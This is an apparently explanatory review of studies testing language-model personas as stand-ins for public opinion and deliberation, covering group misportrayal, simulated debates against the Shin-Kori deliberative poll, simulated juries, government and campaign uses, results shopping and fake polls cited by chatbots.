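The people with the least common reasons often belong to groups that others write about. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) explains why this could mislead a model. Most text online does not state its author's race, gender or disability, and a text that mentions blind people, for example, may well have a sighted author. A model given the persona "a person with impaired vision" may then produce an outsider's idea of what such a person thinks.

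To test this, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Members of each group answered open questions about their lives and about policies such as immigration. People outside the group also answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then used six measures to compare four models' answers with both sets and see whether they were closer to the members' answers or the outsiders' imitations.

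The two policy questions gave 48 comparisons for each group. The models were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 32 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for White people. On the question of what life is like for a member of the group, the models were closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, possibly because White people seldom write about being White, while outsiders imitating them do. The effect therefore varies by group and question, and it can distort the views of a majority as well as a minority.

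GPT-4 made such an error when it wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision and said it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border. The answer bases the person's opinion on their eyesight, even though the topic has little to do with it. A blind resident of the town might object to the apartments because of the rent or the noise, and a persona that only discusses eyesight would leave out both reasons.

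The loss of variety was much more consistent. For all four models and on almost every measure, nearly every group's synthetic answers varied less than the human ones. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers to each question into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. Models writing as non-binary people often produced complaints about others ignoring their pronouns. The human participants gave more complicated accounts, including one from a person who uses both "he" and "they".

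This weakens the hope that free-text answers will capture what multiple-choice questions miss. Ma and colleagues argue that open questions let models produce unexpected themes and the views of people who are hard to survey. But when Wang and colleagues asked models open questions, the answers still covered a narrower range than people's. A model can include the smartphone objection in its answer to an open question, but it may still omit it.

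Giving the persona a name that Americans associate with Black men, such as Darnell Pierre, usually brought the answers closer to those of real Black men than the label "Black man" did. Names also worked for Black women but were less effective for White people. The researchers also raised the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as the human ones.

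A council that only wants a longer list of possible objections may not need demographic labels. In three of the four models, short invented biographies with details such as pets and favourite meals tended to produce the widest range of answers. Descriptions of people's circumstances, such as working nights or having no car, might therefore be more useful for the rezoning than race or gender. They would also avoid suggesting that everyone in a group thinks alike.

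Wang and colleagues ran these tests in the summer of 2023, so the percentages do not describe current models. They expect the problems to persist as long as developers train models to predict online text, but they base this on an argument about causes, not on tests of newer systems. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues raise the same concern in a later paper, *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*. They use the term "epistemic injustice" for models systematically misrepresenting certain groups as sources of knowledge. In the town, this would happen if the council accepted a model's account of how a blind resident finds the new pavements without asking any blind residents.

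### Simulated reasons that make predictions worse

If a model understood why people choose as they do, the reasons it gives should help predict their choices. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) tested this with sunscreen. They showed 94 women in India three products: an Ayurvedic one with plant ingredients, one by a dermatologist, and an expensive Korean one. Each woman rated from 1 to 5 how likely she was to buy each product and explained why.

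A language model sorted the explanations into seven types of reason, such as price, safety and trust in the evidence. Each type was scored +1 if the woman gave it as a reason to buy, −1 if she gave it as a reason not to, and 0 if she did not mention it. A simple statistical model then predicted the ratings. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.86 points when it used only the woman's background, her sunscreen habits and the product's features, and by 0.63 when it also used her reasons.

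Pandey and Jajoo then asked a model from the GPT-5 family to guess the reasons without seeing what the women had written or how they had rated the products. They tested its guesses on 30 difficult cases.

| Reasons used in the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 points |
| None | 1.76 points |
| Human reasons shuffled between cases | 1.85 points |
| Simulated by the language model | 2.28 points |

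The simulated reasons were worse than no reasons, and worse than reasons from a different case. The model named 62.5% of the reasons the women had given, but only 21% of the reasons it named were theirs. Similarly, in DOCKET, long lists covered a fair share of people's points but also included many that nobody had made.

Pandey and Jajoo trace many of the errors to the product descriptions. The model tended to repeat a product's selling points as the customer's reasons for buying it. One woman doubted that plant ingredients could protect her skin, so the "natural" label was a reason for her not to buy, but a simulated customer was likely to count it in the product's favour. A council leaflet in the prompt can inflate predicted support, and it could distort the predicted reasons too. If the leaflet promises a livelier street, the model may list that as an attraction for neighbours who want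 the street to stay quiet.

The comparison somewhat favors the human reasons, because the women wrote them after choosing a rating and some of the text may simply justify the number. That does not explain why simulated reasons did worse than none. The language model had only the background and product information that the statistical model already used, so its guesses had little to add and could easily mislead. Thirty difficult cases about sunscreen are also a small basis for conclusions about public policy. A council could easily repeat the test on a planning proposal with a few dozen residents willing to explain their votes.

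### Missing views in a student assembly

A model's wrong suggestion does less harm when people can discuss and reject it. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) used a model to offer suggestions for discussion at a three-day student assembly on making a university campus more sustainable. The 19 participants were volunteers, and most already cared about the environment. The assembly included no university staff, teachers or local business owners, although its recommendations could affect all of them.

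The students spent half an hour in groups of four or five, drafting questions for a panel of experts while a program transcribed what they said. GPT-4o then used the transcript to invent three people whose views were missing, at least one of whom had little interest in sustainability. Typical examples were a local shop owner and a university maintenance worker. The students picked one, read what that person disagreed with or found missing, and discussed whether to take it into account. They could also ask for a question in that person's name.

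This changed some of the questions. Several invented business owners worried about the cost of the university's plans, and two groups then recommended questions about affordability and the effects on small businesses. Those questions were clear variations on the model's suggestions. One student said that maintenance workers know more about where waste occurs than the university's president does. In a survey afterwards, participants strongly agreed that the tool had prompted discussion of missing perspectives.

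The students rejected most of the model's questions as too general or too similar to their own, partly because GPT-4o had been prompted to keep the questions "relatively general". If only some of the suggestions are good, the tool should work this way, with students rejecting the rest. Reviewing the weak questions took them a few minutes, whereas an automatic summary might have presented those questions to the university as the views of its staff.

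The participants also reported more empathy for people with different views on sustainability. Their average rating rose from 5.47 before the assembly to 6.11 after its first day. But they had also spent that day in other discussions, and there was no comparison group without the tool. Fulay and Roy suggest comparing it with ordinary role-play, which might work just as well. A list of affected groups, written in advance by an organiser, would be an even simpler alternative.

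The study shows that a model can get a group to consider people it had forgotten, but not whether the model represented those people correctly, because Fulay and Roy did not ask any business owners or maintenance staff what they thought of the invented ones. One student warned that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". The town could reduce that risk by checking each suggestion with the people it concerns. If the model brings up a shopkeeper's worry about deliveries during construction, the council can ask shopkeepers near the site whether they share it and what the model left out.

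## Simulated deliberation compared with real deliberation

Suppose the town holds a public meeting on the factory site before the ballot. Some residents will arrive undecided, and others may change their minds when they hear what the cleanup would cost. If the discussion sways enough people, a forecast based on their earlier opinions will be wrong. In the simulated interest-rate committees, averaging the members' separate views worked as well as simulating the debate, but those members were experts with long public records, whereas most residents have never argued about the site.

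To forecast the outcome of a discussion, a simulation has to start from opinions real people hold, and its participants have to respond to one another as people would. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on both requirements in South Korea.

### Opinions before the discussion

Jang and colleagues gave 640 Korean personas eight questions from two national surveys, one on the environment and one on the low birth rate. Each persona included sex, age, education, region, occupation, household and a short life story. Each question offered two priorities, such as tax breaks or cash payments for families.

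The main model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, was off by 31 points on average, and the other five models were off by 23 to 31. Predicting an even split on every question would have been off by only about 9 points, because Koreans were fairly divided on most questions. The personas were often less divided than people were. For instance, all of them preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of people. The surveys had given people longer lists of options than the personas got, but GPT-6-sol did no better with the original questionnaire.

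The researchers also tested whether models could predict which of two groups, such as men and women, gave a position more support. GPT-6-sol got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. No model got more than 51 right. Many of the real differences were so small that reversing them means little, but GPT-6-sol also reversed 19 of the 39 differences larger than five points and got only 14 right.

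The life stories didn't improve accuracy. GPT-6-sol was off by 41 points with no persona, 30 with only sex, age, education and region, and 31 with the full profile. The personas' answers also varied much less than real people's. On the original environmental questions, two personas with the same four traits picked the same two options about 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people.

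### Changing sides without hearing anyone

For the debates, Jang and colleagues put the personas in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Each persona had its own copy of the model, called an agent, which read the whole transcript and spoke once in each of three rounds. The agents gave their preferences in a private survey before the debate and after every round. They answered one another's points, and 41% to 50% of them switched sides, depending on the model.

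The researchers tested whether the better arguments had won, as the transcripts seem to show, by running the same agents again in a "sealed monologue". Each agent still made three statements and answered the surveys, but it could see only its own earlier statements. The table shows support for the first of the two priorities in each question. Every debate and monologue group began at 50%.

| GPT-6-sol | People in the survey | Personas in the survey | After the debate | After the monologue |
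|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment over economic growth | 68% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Penalties over voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% | 42% | 33% |
| Flood and heat protection over renewables | 70% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Solar and wind technology over recycling | 51% | 12% | 25% | 24% |
| More childcare over a better curriculum | 58% | 79% | 93% | 97% |
| Tax breaks over cash for families | 56% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
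| Easier housing loans over reserved homes | 53% | 98% | 95% | 93% |

(The question on parental leave is missing because too few personas chose higher pay to form balanced groups.)

When agents could not read each other's arguments, 39% to 44% of them still switched sides, and the groups' final positions were almost the same as when they could. If another agent's argument had persuaded an agent to switch from tax breaks to cash, for example, hiding that argument should have prevented the switch. Most of the movement therefore did not depend on persuasion by other agents.

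Repeating the survey changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers but left the groups close to an even split. The drift seems to occur only when the agent writes something, though the study does not establish why. Groups can also drift away from the model's default position. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol chose solar and wind technology every time, but the groups moved towards the other side, which 88% of the personas had picked in the survey.

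Hearing the other agents had a small effect, changing a group's final count by about 0.3 agents more than rerunning the monologue did. Most of this effect was on the question about penalties, where the personas were most divided. But on six of the seven questions, it made little difference whether a group began evenly split or unanimous. With another OpenAI model, GPT-6-luna, groups that had unanimously preferred a better curriculum ended up unanimously preferring more childcare.

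Adding a line to the first-round prompt that reminded agents which side they had chosen stopped most of the switching. The share of GPT-6-sol's agents that switched fell from 48% to zero, and in the other models the share fell to 15% or less.

### The Shin-Kori deliberative poll

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, gives them balanced information and time to discuss it and question experts, and then surveys them again. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, developed the method to find out what the public would think if it knew more about an issue.

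South Korea held a public deliberation in 2017, after President Moon Jae-in suspended work on two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, describes the process. The organisers surveyed 20,000 people and chose 500 of the 5,981 who were willing to take part. The participants received video lectures and a 70-page book with a chapter from each side. A month after an orientation, 471 of them met for three days of presentations, questions and hour-long discussions in groups of nine or ten. Many complained that the discussions were too short.

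The panel voted 59.5% to 40.5% to finish the reactors, and the government did so. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reports that 53.2% of the same panel wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, so the vote was not a general endorsement of it.

Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey. They chose the records to match the panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinions. The personas included each respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion of the reactors. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and debated in groups of six. The table shows support for finishing the reactors among those who took a side.

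| | First survey | After the information | After the debate | After the monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Real panel* | *57.0%* | *59.3%* | *59.2%* | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
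| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority against finishing the reactors. GPT-6-luna and Qwen came close to the real figure after reading the summaries, but only because they started too high and moved in the opposite direction from the real panel.

The panel's figures look almost flat because they leave out undecided members, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. Across the whole panel, support for finishing the reactors rose from about 37% to 57%, while opposition rose from about 28% to 39%. This fits the commission head's statement at the time that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views (Jung, 2017). When the agents could also answer "undecided", between 11% and 67% of them did so in the first survey, depending on the model.

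The models predicted differences between groups better here. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the models ordered them correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. These personas included each person's party, which the earlier ones had not, and this may explain much of the improvement. Average errors within groups were still 10 to 32 points.

The forecasts were poor even though every model, when asked directly, correctly answered that the panel had recommended finishing the reactors. When the researchers gave the plant a fictional name, no model came more than two points closer to the real result, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final figure fell from 45% to 19%, so recognising the case may have improved its original forecast.

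In another experiment, agents received an argument against their current position, and only its stated source varied. GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides 18% of the time when the argument was attributed to another participant, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, 75% when no source was given and 93% when it was presented as the agent's own previous statement. In all six models, agents were less likely to accept an argument attributed to another participant than the same argument with no source.

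The real panel had a month of study and three days together, while the agents had only two summaries and three rounds of short statements. This weak imitation could explain why the agents' opinions changed differently from the panel's, but not why five of the six models were already significantly wrong in the first survey.

Simulations of an American deliberative poll were similarly inaccurate. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compared AI personas with participants in America in One Room, which brought together 526 registered voters in 2019. After the event, participants' hostility to supporters of the other party had fallen by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Among personas that had read balanced briefings, hostility rose by 0.50 points with GPT-5.1, fell by 1.0 to 1.4 points with Gemini, Claude and Llama, and barely changed with DeepSeek.

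Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefings with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. Hostility still fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, so attitudes can appear to soften for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Adding a simulated discussion reduced GPT-5.1's error but greatly increased Gemini's.

### Groups that start out too similar

People bring different opinions to a discussion, but simulated groups may have few differences to discuss. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examined 1,980 runs with five agents each, on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study an issue and make recommendations. The agents held a discussion in two thirds of the runs, and in the rest they only answered a survey twice.

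Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between two participants' survey answers. Among people, it was 18.8 before deliberation and 17.6 afterwards. Among agents that received detailed instructions on how to deliberate, it was 6.5 before and 6.8 afterwards. The simulated groups began with about a third of the human diversity, and their answers moved very slightly apart, while people's answers moved closer together.

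The design partly explains the low starting figure. Most groups consisted of five copies of one model with identical instructions and no personas. Groups that mixed different companies' models reached about 9.5, still only half the human figure. The second survey also showed agents their earlier answers, which may have kept them from changing those answers, as the reminder did in the Korean debates.

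People can disagree and still reason consistently, so Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate statements about an issue and rank possible policies. For each pair of participants, let a be the correlation between their ratings and b the correlation between their rankings:

index = 1 − 2 × (average of |a − b| over all pairs)

If two residents' ratings correlate at 0.6 and their rankings at 0.2, the index for that pair is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. It would be 1 if both correlations were 0.6 or both were −0.6, because the two people would then disagree about policy as much as they disagree about the considerations behind it. Deliberation raised the index by 0.099 among people and by 0.029 among agents with the detailed instructions. The margins of error overlap, so this is weaker evidence than the gap in diversity.

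In a smaller test of 60 discussions, Flechtner built personas from five clusters of real participants' opinions. Starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve. The agents came to agree more on the considerations but not on policy, whereas people had come to agree more on both.

### Consensus in one simulation, deadlock in another

Shao's study, in which simulated groups agreed too often, used a logic puzzle called the Wason task. Participants see four cards and a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other", and choose which cards to turn over to test it. The correct choice is every card showing a vowel or an odd number. Shao used a DeepSeek model to re-run 100 text chats between people, giving each agent one participant's answer from before the discussion.

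Of the 45 human groups in which every person had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. The simulated groups did so 85% of the time in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. Across all 100 groups, the recorded human rate was 24%, but that figure includes silent members whose answers the system never updated, so the smaller set is a fairer comparison.

When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99% of the reasoning-mode agent groups still agreed, but 74% of all agent groups agreed on a wrong answer.

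Shao also hid the agents' messages from one another, which cut full agreement from 87% to 31% in chat mode but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode. The chat-mode agents therefore influenced each other far more than the agents in the Korean debates did, while the reasoning-mode agents mostly reached the same answer on their own. *DEBATE* (2025) compared agents with 697 four-person groups on less clear-cut topics. Its agents also agreed with one another too quickly, though training them on human discussions helped.

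*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) found the reverse. The study recreated the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit a murder defendant. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each played all twelve jurors in nine runs. Of the 18 runs, 17 ended without a verdict and one ended in acquittal. GPT-4o's juries averaged about one changed vote per run, even with an instruction to keep an open mind. The same instruction raised Llama's average from two to six.

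The personas are one likely cause of the deadlock. Each described the juror's temperament, the arguments he would make and, in most runs, his initial vote. In the Korean debates, a single reminder of an agent's position stopped most switching. So the same model can produce a landslide or a deadlock, depending on whether the prompt fixes the agents' positions.

But Shao's main test also told agents to defend their original answers and repeated those answers at every turn, and most groups still agreed. The difference may be that the puzzle has a correct answer, so a model that works it out may switch to it, while nothing in the film's case settles the verdict that way. When Shao replayed a classroom discussion about the ethics of AI in hiring, which has no correct answer, the simulated students moved together less than the real ones did. They moved about 64% as much when the prompt repeated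 their original answers at every turn, as in the main test, and about a third as much when it did not. This result is only suggestive because the discussion involved five groups and 20 students.

Group size matters too. If each member independently has a 95% chance of ending on the majority's side, a group of four will be unanimous 81% of the time, but a group of twelve only 54%. Shao's groups averaged about four people, while Ersoz required twelve jurors to be unanimous. But the unanimity requirement is not the whole explanation, because *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that simulated jurors stuck to early impressions in a simplified court that did not require unanimity.

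Ersoz also stopped a run after three votes in a row without a change. The runs lasted 36 to 84 turns, or three to seven statements per juror on average. Ersoz takes the lack of movement as evidence of real deadlock, but no run continued past that point, so it is unknown whether any jurors would eventually have changed their vote. Shao's result does not depend on when the discussions stopped, since agreement was just as common when every group had to continue to a fixed limit.

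Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's stubbornness to heavier training on human ratings, but the two models differ in many other ways, and each condition had only three runs. The study also had no human jury for comparison, and a film's plot is not evidence of how real juries behave.

### What happens to the minority

In Shao's 45 comparable groups, some disagreement remained in about half of the human discussions but in only 15% of the simulated ones in chat mode and 4% in reasoning mode. About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, while almost every agent posted at least one. A town that simulated its public meeting this way would probably underestimate how many people leave unconvinced, and it would learn little about those who say nothing.

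In the Korean debates, a view that most people held could lose nearly all its support among the agents. Among Koreans, 56% supported tax breaks for families. Half the agents supported them at the start, but only 1% did at the end. A view that loses a simulated debate is therefore not necessarily a minority view in the population.

Flechtner's main groups often lacked minority views from the start, while the groups with personas could give those views too much weight. On one energy topic, the five clusters contained 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 of the 29 real participants, but each cluster supplied one of the five agents. One person's outlook was therefore represented as heavily as the outlook of 14 others. Giving each cluster one agent helps ensure that the group hears unusual arguments, but it doesn't help predict how the group will vote.

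In the jury simulation, the lone dissenter raised reasonable doubts in every run, but the other jurors seldom changed their votes in response. Some agents, mostly those running on Llama, announced a unanimous verdict that the jury had not reached. A summary based on that announcement would leave out his dissent, even though the recorded votes still included it.

### Finding arguments instead of predicting opinion

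Jang and colleagues conclude that simulated deliberation should not stand in for the public, but see more promise in using it to raise arguments for people to consider. GPT-6-sol's agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first statement and 4.1 over the whole debate, and about three quarters gave reasons for both sides. Flechtner similarly accepts models that give people material for their own discussion, but not models that act as participants whose judgement counts.

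Errors in predicted support matter less for this purpose, but the simulated debates still have to produce the arguments that people would make. The Korean study could not test this because its surveys recorded only opinions. Many of the model-written objections to American regulations sounded plausible but matched nothing that real commenters had said, which is a reason for caution.

Researchers would also have to show that a simulated debate finds more arguments than simply asking a model for arguments on both sides. In the Korean study, agents scored at least as well on justifying their views in sealed monologues as in debates, so the exchange between agents may add little. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of words and count the real arguments each one finds, with a separate count for those that only a few people made.

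In each of the Shin-Kori poll's four sessions, every small group wrote one question for each side's experts, for a total of roughly 400 questions. If the organisers kept these questions, researchers could check how many of them also come up in a simulated debate, including those that only one group asked.

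## Use in government and campaigns, and the risks for policy design

At least one government already uses simulated people to find objections rather than to predict votes. *Before It Goes Public* (September 2026), from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, describes Echo, an app the agency built for civil servants. An officer pastes in a draft announcement, along with any pictures, and personas with different Singaporean profiles describe how they might react. The team built the personas from transcripts of focus groups, the small discussions that agencies hold before major announcements.

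Echo is meant to catch messages that backfire, such as a British government poster from January 2021. The poster urged people to stay at home during the pandemic but showed women cleaning, teaching and looking after children while the only man sat on a sofa. The public argued about housework, and the government withdrew the poster within days.

The team tested Echo on a sample Budget announcement about a scheme that pays part of lower-paid workers' wage rises for three years. For a small-business owner persona, Echo generated objections to the cost, the regulation and the strain on staffing. For a "critical intellectual" persona, it generated a question about what would change after the three years.

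The business owner persona's objections matched what employers had said in earlier focus groups. Because the team built the personas from such discussions, the match shows that the persona can repeat its source material but is weak evidence of accuracy. A stronger test would be to show the same draft to new focus groups and count how many of their objections Echo had already raised.

GovTech Singapore describes the reactions of Echo's personas as hypotheses, not predictions of public opinion. Focus groups can take months to organise, so agencies cannot test every draft on real people. GovTech wants officers to use Echo to bring sharper questions to focus groups, not to hold fewer of them. Alex Roberts, a director in Australia's Department of Finance, similarly suggests asking an ordinary chatbot to criticise a draft as a hostile stakeholder would, but adds that this does not replace consultation.

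### Simulated focus groups in campaigns

Political parties also use focus groups, and *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when a simulated group is acceptable. The rules exclude simulation when a party wants to learn how voters form their views while talking to one another, because simulated participants agree too readily, drift away from their personas and lose minority views. If the party wants to compare options, such as three slogans, whether simulation is acceptable depends on how it will use the result.

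| Use of the result | Minimum that Novelli and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Personas written from a prompt, or based on data about voters |
| Reversible decisions, such as scheduling | Personas based on data, with a check against real people |
| Advertising or targeting voters | A simulation adjusted to real people's answers, then live tests before the party goes ahead |
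| Learning how voters form their views | A human focus group, with AI only assisting |

In an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Novelli said that no party should base a decision such as joining an alliance on a simulated group.

The rules are sensible, but they rely heavily on how much real data the personas are built from. Even digital twins built from hundreds of a person's own answers predicted that person's other answers poorly. A party could follow the second row of the table and still get poor predictions from its personas.

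Novelli and colleagues also expect parties to lose skills. They argue that staff under time pressure will choose a simulation that takes hours over a focus group that takes weeks, and that after several campaigns fewer staff will be able to tell polite agreement from enthusiasm. The argument is based on older research on automation, not on evidence from parties. They accept that a party that has never run focus groups might gain from a cheap substitute.

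### Other systems, and how their results held up

Some systems go further than Echo and replace human respondents with synthetic ones. *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (Petit and Pachot, 2025) describes Pollitics, a polling platform that puts a user's question to synthetic respondents drawn from official statistics. Petit and Pachot also built a tool for monitoring the local economy around Lyon, Saint-Étienne and Roanne, with about 100,000 synthetic inhabitants in 570 French municipalities. The opinions of a synthetic population may still be wrong even if it matches the official figures on age and work exactly, because those figures do not cover opinions.

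No public body appears to have published a comparison of simulated and real public reactions to the same policy. The clearest mismatches between simulated and real responses come from elections and surveys, such as the Makerfield by-election, where most of the models predicted the wrong winner.

The polling company Ipsos followed five AI personas through the 2024 British general election. Research Live's *What can AI personas tell us about the UK general election?* reports that three of them chose the candidate who won their constituency, and presents this as a sign of realism. But many real voters back losing candidates, so a persona that did the same would not have been wrong. All five personas decided to vote, although turnout was about 60%. Five personas are too few to show whether the method is accurate.

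### Dropped proposals never reach a vote

If a council drops a plan because a model predicts that voters will reject it, there is no ballot to show whether the prediction was wrong. Ballots still reveal when the model wrongly predicts that a plan will pass, so a model can appear perfectly accurate if its only errors are predictions of defeat that were never tested.

The 48 Swiss votes in Barmettler's study show how a government could miss a model's errors if it held votes only on proposals the model supported. Mistral Large answered Yes to eight proposals, and voters accepted all eight. A government that put only those eight on the ballot would have seen no errors, but it would have dropped 14 other proposals that voters accepted. A government that followed Grok would have won all three of its votes and dropped 19 proposals that voters accepted. The models were giving their default positions,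 not forecasts, but a government that relied on overly pessimistic forecasts would miss errors in the same way.

Simulation is appealing partly because it can screen out policies early. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for shortlisting measures against harms from AI. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against political manipulation, giving more than two billion possible combinations (2³¹). A search program tries many of these combinations. For each one, a language model rewrites short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force, and another model, adjusted to match human ratings, scores how severe and widespread the harm seems in the rewritten stories.

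No panel of people could compare so many combinations. Barnett and colleagues present the shortlist as a starting point for deliberation and say that simulations should never replace decision-makers. But people will probably not deliberate on combinations that the program leaves out.

The best defence of dropping plans because of a forecast is that politicians have always dropped plans on a guess. A council can also store a forecast and check it later, whereas a councillor's hunch usually leaves no record. Human surveys also lead councils to abandon plans without a vote, but their expense limits how many ideas a council can screen. Forecasts cost almost nothing, so a council can use them to reject hundreds of ideas before anyone outside the council hears of them.

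### Trying models until one agrees

Novelli and colleagues warn of "results shopping", in which a party faction keeps ordering simulations until it gets the result it wants. Suppose true support for a plan is 45%, and different versions of a prompt produce forecasts that average 45%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each version has a 16% chance of predicting a majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one version predicts a majority is 58% with five versions and 82% with ten.

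Versions of one prompt tend to share errors, so the real chances would be lower. A designer can also change the result by switching models. For the same real panel in the Shin-Kori test, six models' estimates of initial support for finishing the reactors ranged from 29% to 89%. Reordering the facts in the personas, as Shor and colleagues did, can change the result too.

A designer can skew a forecast without being dishonest. Someone who expects a plan to be popular and gets a forecast of 38% will look for a mistake in the prompt, and may stop looking when a new version gives 52%. These results show how much freedom a designer has to change the forecast, but nobody appears to have measured how often policy teams use it.

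Value judgements add another choice. The method of Barnett and colleagues ranks each combination of measures by a score that, simplified, is:

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public preference

With equal weights, the program chose only a few cheap and popular measures, but it chose a long and varied list when harm reduction had more weight. One of the method's aims is to show how priorities change the outcome, which is useful. But a team that sees the lists before settling on weights can pick the ones that favour its preferred measure.

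Human research is open to the same abuse. Novelli and colleagues point to the British Labour Party, where people selectively used or leaked focus-group findings to influence internal debates. They also note that researchers can repeat a simulation with everything held constant, which they can't do with a live group. That makes simulations easier to audit, provided the team keeps every run. But simulations are also cheaper to repeat until one gives the desired result. Twenty surveys at $20,000 each would cost $400,000, while twenty simulations may cost a few dollars.

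### Errors about people who cannot easily correct them

Relying on these forecasts can disadvantage a small group in three ways at once. Models have less text by its members to learn from, and errors about the group are hard to see in the vote total because it casts few of the votes. Its members may also lack the time or money to challenge the forecast. Tenants on short leases, for example, probably can't pay for their own survey as a homeowners' association in a rich suburb can.

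Ratto found larger errors for disadvantaged groups, and Shor and colleagues found larger errors for uncommon ones. Both findings fit the first part of this mechanism. Barnett and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that language models are better at averages and general norms than at the behaviour of particular groups, especially marginalised ones.

Basing personas on real discussions helps only the people who took part in those discussions. Novelli and colleagues note that focus groups tend to attract people with flexible schedules, such as retirees and students, and miss those who are busy or often on the move. A tool like Echo could leave out the same people. Collecting more data about them would help, but records of political opinions are sensitive, and vulnerable people may have good reasons not to share their views.

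As supporters of synthetic samples point out, surveys and public meetings miss the same people. A persona of a night-shift worker may at least remind the council that such people exist, but it does not show what they think. For the factory site, the council could ask all 100 voters beside it. Ten-minute visits would take about 17 hours in total, not counting walking time.

### Fake polls in the sources that models read

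In October 2026, a company called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been publishing fabricated surveys. Greene (2026) reports in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* that the company called this an "experimental project" to expose the polling industry's weaknesses. Greenwood (2026) reports in *'It's Misinformation'* that major poll trackers, such as those of the *New York Times* and Nate Silver, had included the company's figures for months.

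The trackers had made some checks on Wedgewood. The *Times* asked who the pollsters were, how they found and weighted their respondents, and who paid for the work. FiftyPlusOne, another tracker, confirmed that one of the two people named had worked in polling (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026, *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*). The fraud came out only after Wedgewood handed over what it said were its raw survey data. FiftyPlusOne investigated the data, and Wedgewood confessed five days after sharing them.

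In June, one of the fake polls put Mallory McMorrow in single digits in the race for Michigan's Democratic Senate nomination (Jackson, 2026, *Michigan pollsters react to fake polling scandal*). McMorrow says her fundraising "dried up" and reporters began calling to ask whether she would quit. She left the race before the primary. Nobody can say how she would have done without the poll, just as nobody can say how a dropped proposal would have done if it had gone ahead.

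The figures also reached chatbots. For *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), Innovating for the Public Good collected 151,872 answers about 63 midterm races from seven chatbots and search services. It found Wedgewood polls in 869 of those answers, covering 15 races.

| | Answers that quoted a Wedgewood poll |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 298 |
| ChatGPT | 258 |
| Claude | 147 |
| Perplexity | 79 |
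| Google Search | 41 |
| Google AI Mode | 33 |
| Gemini | 13 |

None of the services cited Wedgewood's own website. Most of the answers cited poll trackers, so a user who checked the source would usually have found a respectable one. The 869 answers are only about 0.6% of the total. The sample ends on the day of the confession, so it does not show how quickly the figures disappeared. Until then, the chatbots had made the same mistake as the *New York Times*. Few voters may have seen it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey which found that only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information on the 2026 election.

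Fake polls can distort local forecasts more than national ones because local forecasts usually draw on fewer real polls. If a tracker averages nine real polls at 47% and one fake poll at 60%, the result is 48.3%. With only one real poll, it is 53.5%, and with none, it is 60%. The factory site has no polls, so one invented survey on a local website could determine the forecast a chatbot gives the council.

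Honestly labelled synthetic polls could have a similar effect if later models use them as evidence of what people think. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University, told Karpas that she fears political leaders will learn about the public from AI and then repeat that artificial picture to the public.

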